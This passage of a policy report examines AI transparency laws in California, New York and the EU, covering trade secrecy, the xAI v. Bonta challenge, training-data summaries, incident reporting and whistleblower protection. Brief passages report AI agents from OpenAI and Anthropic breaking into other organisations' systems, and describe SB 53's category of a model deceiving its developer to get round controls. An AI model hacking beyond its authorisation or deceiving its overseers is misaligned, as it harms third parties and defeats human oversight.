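Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, point out that companies can use trade secret law to hide dangerous, wrongful or biased conduct as well as to protect useful research. A judge who has seen the evidence can tell these uses apart, as Chhabria did, but only if somebody has brought a lawsuit in which the evidence is relevant.

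Secrecy after a review can do most harm to other people whom the same system was used to judge. The order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have let them use TrueAllele's code only for his defence. If their expert had found a serious error, the order could have stopped the expert from telling another defendant's lawyers. In 2017 a federal judge lifted the protective order on FST's code, which then became public, so people already convicted partly on the program's results could have it examined too.

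## What must developers disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

A court orders disclosure only in a case someone has already brought, and often only the two sides see the evidence. California, New York and the European Union also require AI developers to disclose some information routinely. Their laws differ in what developers must disclose, who receives it and who decides what is too secret to include.

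| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom | Who decides what is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of its training data | The public | In practice the developer, by choosing how much detail to give |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public, except for incidents and risks from internal use, which go to a state office | The developer, which must explain its redactions |
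| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and a state office | The developer, under similar rules |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Training data, on an official template | The public | In practice the developer, within the limits of the template |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Design, training and testing | The EU's AI Office, on request | Officials see the secrets but must protect them |

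### Twelve topics about training data

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and covers those released to Californians since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics:

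- **Origin:** who supplied or owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data, which is data generated by AI.
- **Contents:** how many data points there are, what kinds, and how they serve the system's purpose.
- **Legal status:** whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers.
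- **History:** when the developer collected the data, when it first used it, and how it cleaned or changed it.

According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), neither the statute nor any official guidance explains how much detail a high-level summary needs. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. Penalties under that law go up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

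### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that the law violates the US Constitution in three ways:

- **Taking property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that information about its datasets is a trade secret, and that California would destroy its value by forcing xAI to publish it.
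- **Compelling speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI argues that customers care about how a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the details of its training data.
- **Vagueness.** xAI argues that the law leaves unclear which systems and datasets it covers and how much detail it requires, so a cautious developer has to disclose too much.

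On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but not that xAI had identified one. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

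xAI would not have had to publish a secret to prove that it had one. Companies that sue each other over trade secrets routinely ask to file the details under seal, so that the judge and the other side can read them but the public cannot.

Bernal was also unconvinced that "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint.

The speech claim came closest to succeeding, and its outcome depends largely on which legal test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason for the law, and the law would have to fit that reason closely. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. Bernal chose an intermediate test for commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between AI products. Under that test, the law must directly advance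 a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the summaries. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, but the judges' reasoning could settle much of the case.

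One of the Ninth Circuit's own decisions helps xAI. As Lawfare explains, the court in 2024 blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation in categories chosen by the state. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replies that AB 2013 concerns facts about a product, which Bonta called "classic commercial speech" in his brief. LawAI, which analyses AI law, also finds part of xAI's argument weak, because the statute requires disclosure about the sources and technical characteristics of data, not about bias or other disputed subjects.

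A broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

### When is forced disclosure a taking?

The leading case on xAI's property claim is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the agency to publish such studies and use them when assessing competitors' products.

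The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret is property and that publishing it destroys the owner's right to keep others out. Whether Monsanto deserved compensation depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each study:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect any. Publishing these studies was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let companies mark information as a trade secret and promised to keep it confidential. Publishing these studies would be a taking.
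- From October 1978 the law warned companies that the agency could publish safety data. A company that still applied had accepted disclosure as the price of selling its product, so there was no taking.

Even for the studies from the middle period, the Court did not stop publication. Monsanto could seek payment instead.

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Under *Monsanto*, xAI would find it hard to claim compensation for models it developed later, because it knew the law's terms before it offered those models to Californians. It has a better case for earlier models, such as the first Grok, released in 2023, but it would probably still need to show that the government had given it some assurance of confidentiality.

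xAI could reply that Monsanto needed the government's permission to sell pesticides, while nobody needs permission to sell a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A model that can help people carry out cyberattacks is arguably closer to a pesticide than to a raisin. But that is a better argument for making developers publish safety tests than for making them name their data suppliers.

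The Court also pointed out in *Monsanto* that a company has no takings claim if published data reveals harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product. By the same reasoning, a developer forced to publish a bad safety result could not demand compensation for the customers it lost.

### Two summaries from OpenAI

The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI has published summaries under both laws: *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and, for the EU, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

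| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All of OpenAI's public systems in California | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases |
| Length | A few paragraphs | Seven pages |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video |
| Named sources | None | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and GPTBot, OpenAI's own web crawler |
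| Copyright | Some data may be protected | OpenAI respects websites' opt-outs and filters out known piracy sites |
| Dates of collection | Since about 2018 | About March 2013 to May 2026, for crawled data |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models it does not name |

Website owners can test one of the European claims. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect. An owner who has barred GPTBot can search the site's logs for later visits, which would be evidence against the claim. Owners can also look for their pages in Common Crawl. But OpenAI filtered that archive before training and has not published what it kept, so finding a page there doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was trained on it.

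Outsiders can also compare the two documents and ask OpenAI about specific discrepancies. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary gives a starting date of March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the earlier date may refer to old pages that somebody else archived.

Outsiders cannot check most of the rest, including the amount of data and how well the piracy filter worked. The template also asks for the most relevant domain names the developer crawled, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content taken. OpenAI gave only categories, such as "legal and government resources", so a publisher cannot tell whether its site was a major source.

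Anthropic's California summary has similar gaps. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston points out that Anthropic refers readers to its models' technical reports for the dates of data collection, but the report on Claude Opus 4.7 does not give them. Anthropic also describes its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best among its peers.

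AB 2013 also does not require developers to disclose some of the information most relevant to safety. In a brief in the xAI case, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers warn that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination. But Johnston notes that the law does not require developers to disclose whether the data included benchmark questions or information about biological weapons.

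The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the European summaries using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The grades measure how informative a summary is, not whether it is true. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed text, gets the highest grades. It has less to lose by naming its sources, since competitors can already use them. The lab found 80 summaries, but none for 46 models that seem to need one.

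### Safety reports in California and New York

SB 53 also took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to involve any.

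They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries.

Developers may redact the published documents on the same grounds that Illinois allows for audit reports, such as trade secrecy and cybersecurity. They must likewise describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years, so the attorney general can request it in an investigation. But no official has to approve a redaction before publication, so an unjustified one could go unnoticed.

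SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this requirement, even though hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
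- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

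Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and the damage was not catastrophic. The fourth kind of event is the closest match. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But the break-in would qualify only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies.

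New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it will help only with incidents the law covers, and the law's definitions largely follow California's.

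### What Europe's regulator can see

The EU AI Act requires developers to give regulators much more than they publish. The developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's design and training process, the origin and selection of its data, and the computing power used. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their safety tests in detail. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand these documents.

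The developer has no general right to withhold an answer because it contains trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to request only the information they strictly need, keep it confidential, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. A regulator can therefore check a public claim against confidential records, much as an Austrian authority or court can check the explanation of a credit score.

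The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate models and can request access to source code. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but did not delay these powers.

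The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at developers that had not published a training summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. Developers can be fined for misleading answers.

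The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents, partly because the Act mainly regulates models on the European market and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype.

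Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the AI Office's known enforcement has consisted of asking questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each developer the Office wrote to.

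### Employees who report wrongdoing

An employee may know that a developer's public statement is false even when no outsider could tell. But the proof may be a trade secret, and the employer could sue anyone who reveals it.

Since 2016, American law has protected employees from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee whose agreement omits it.

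The immunity does not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it helps little if a dangerous practice is legal. SB 53 goes further for employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. It bars developers from punishing them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

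Neither law would clearly protect an employee who took a concern directly to METR, and the OpenAI dismissals may have made staff more cautious about doing so. As developers give outside evaluators a larger role, legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell.

The EU's trade secrets directive is broader in one respect, because it excuses a person who reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, even if they reveal it to someone other than an official. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act, though they must normally use internal or official channels before going public.

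### Do these laws produce verified claims?

Most of these laws require developers to make claims but do not require anyone to check them. The laws can still make false claims riskier for developers. SB 53, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which may be too little to deter a large company. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A fine that large would deter a lie worth €10 million to the company even if the chance of detection were just under 2%.

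*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two American senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a false statement left uncorrected for a year could cost about $91 million.

Larger penalties do not help if a claim is too vague to be false. No discovery about OpenAI's training data could contradict its statement that the data "may be protected by copyright". Anthropic similarly told Californians that its data may include material covered by other people's rights. That statement was vague enough to be consistent with court records, which had already shown that the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Regulators could make the summaries more useful by rejecting answers that would be true of almost any developer.

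The documentation that developers give EU regulators privately is more likely to lead to verified claims, because officials can check it against the model and demand more evidence. Illinois will go further in 2028, when it starts requiring outside audits. Even in the EU, the public will often learn only whether the regulator acted. If it didn't, outsiders won't know whether it investigated and found no problem or didn't investigate.

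### Should outside testing be compulsory?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an American law that would require the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

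If testing were compulsory, a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by refusing access, as it can in a voluntary review. Compulsory testing could also be easier to defend in court than AB 2013. If the testers were bound to secrecy, the developer would keep its trade secret and have a weaker claim that the government had taken its property. The First Amendment argument might be weaker too, because PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to the government.

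David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term refers to an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic already has METR staff working inside the company, so compulsory testing might cost it less than it would cost competitors without such arrangements. Smaller developers might also struggle to pay for tests that a large company could easily afford.

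A revenue threshold would deal with much of the cost problem. If the law covered only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's main requirements do, a $1 million audit would cost each company less than 0.2% of its revenue. Large developers could still influence the tests, because they employ many of the people who know how to design them, and they could favour tests that their own models already pass. A public body that chose both the tests and the testers would limit that influence, but it would need enough experts of its own.
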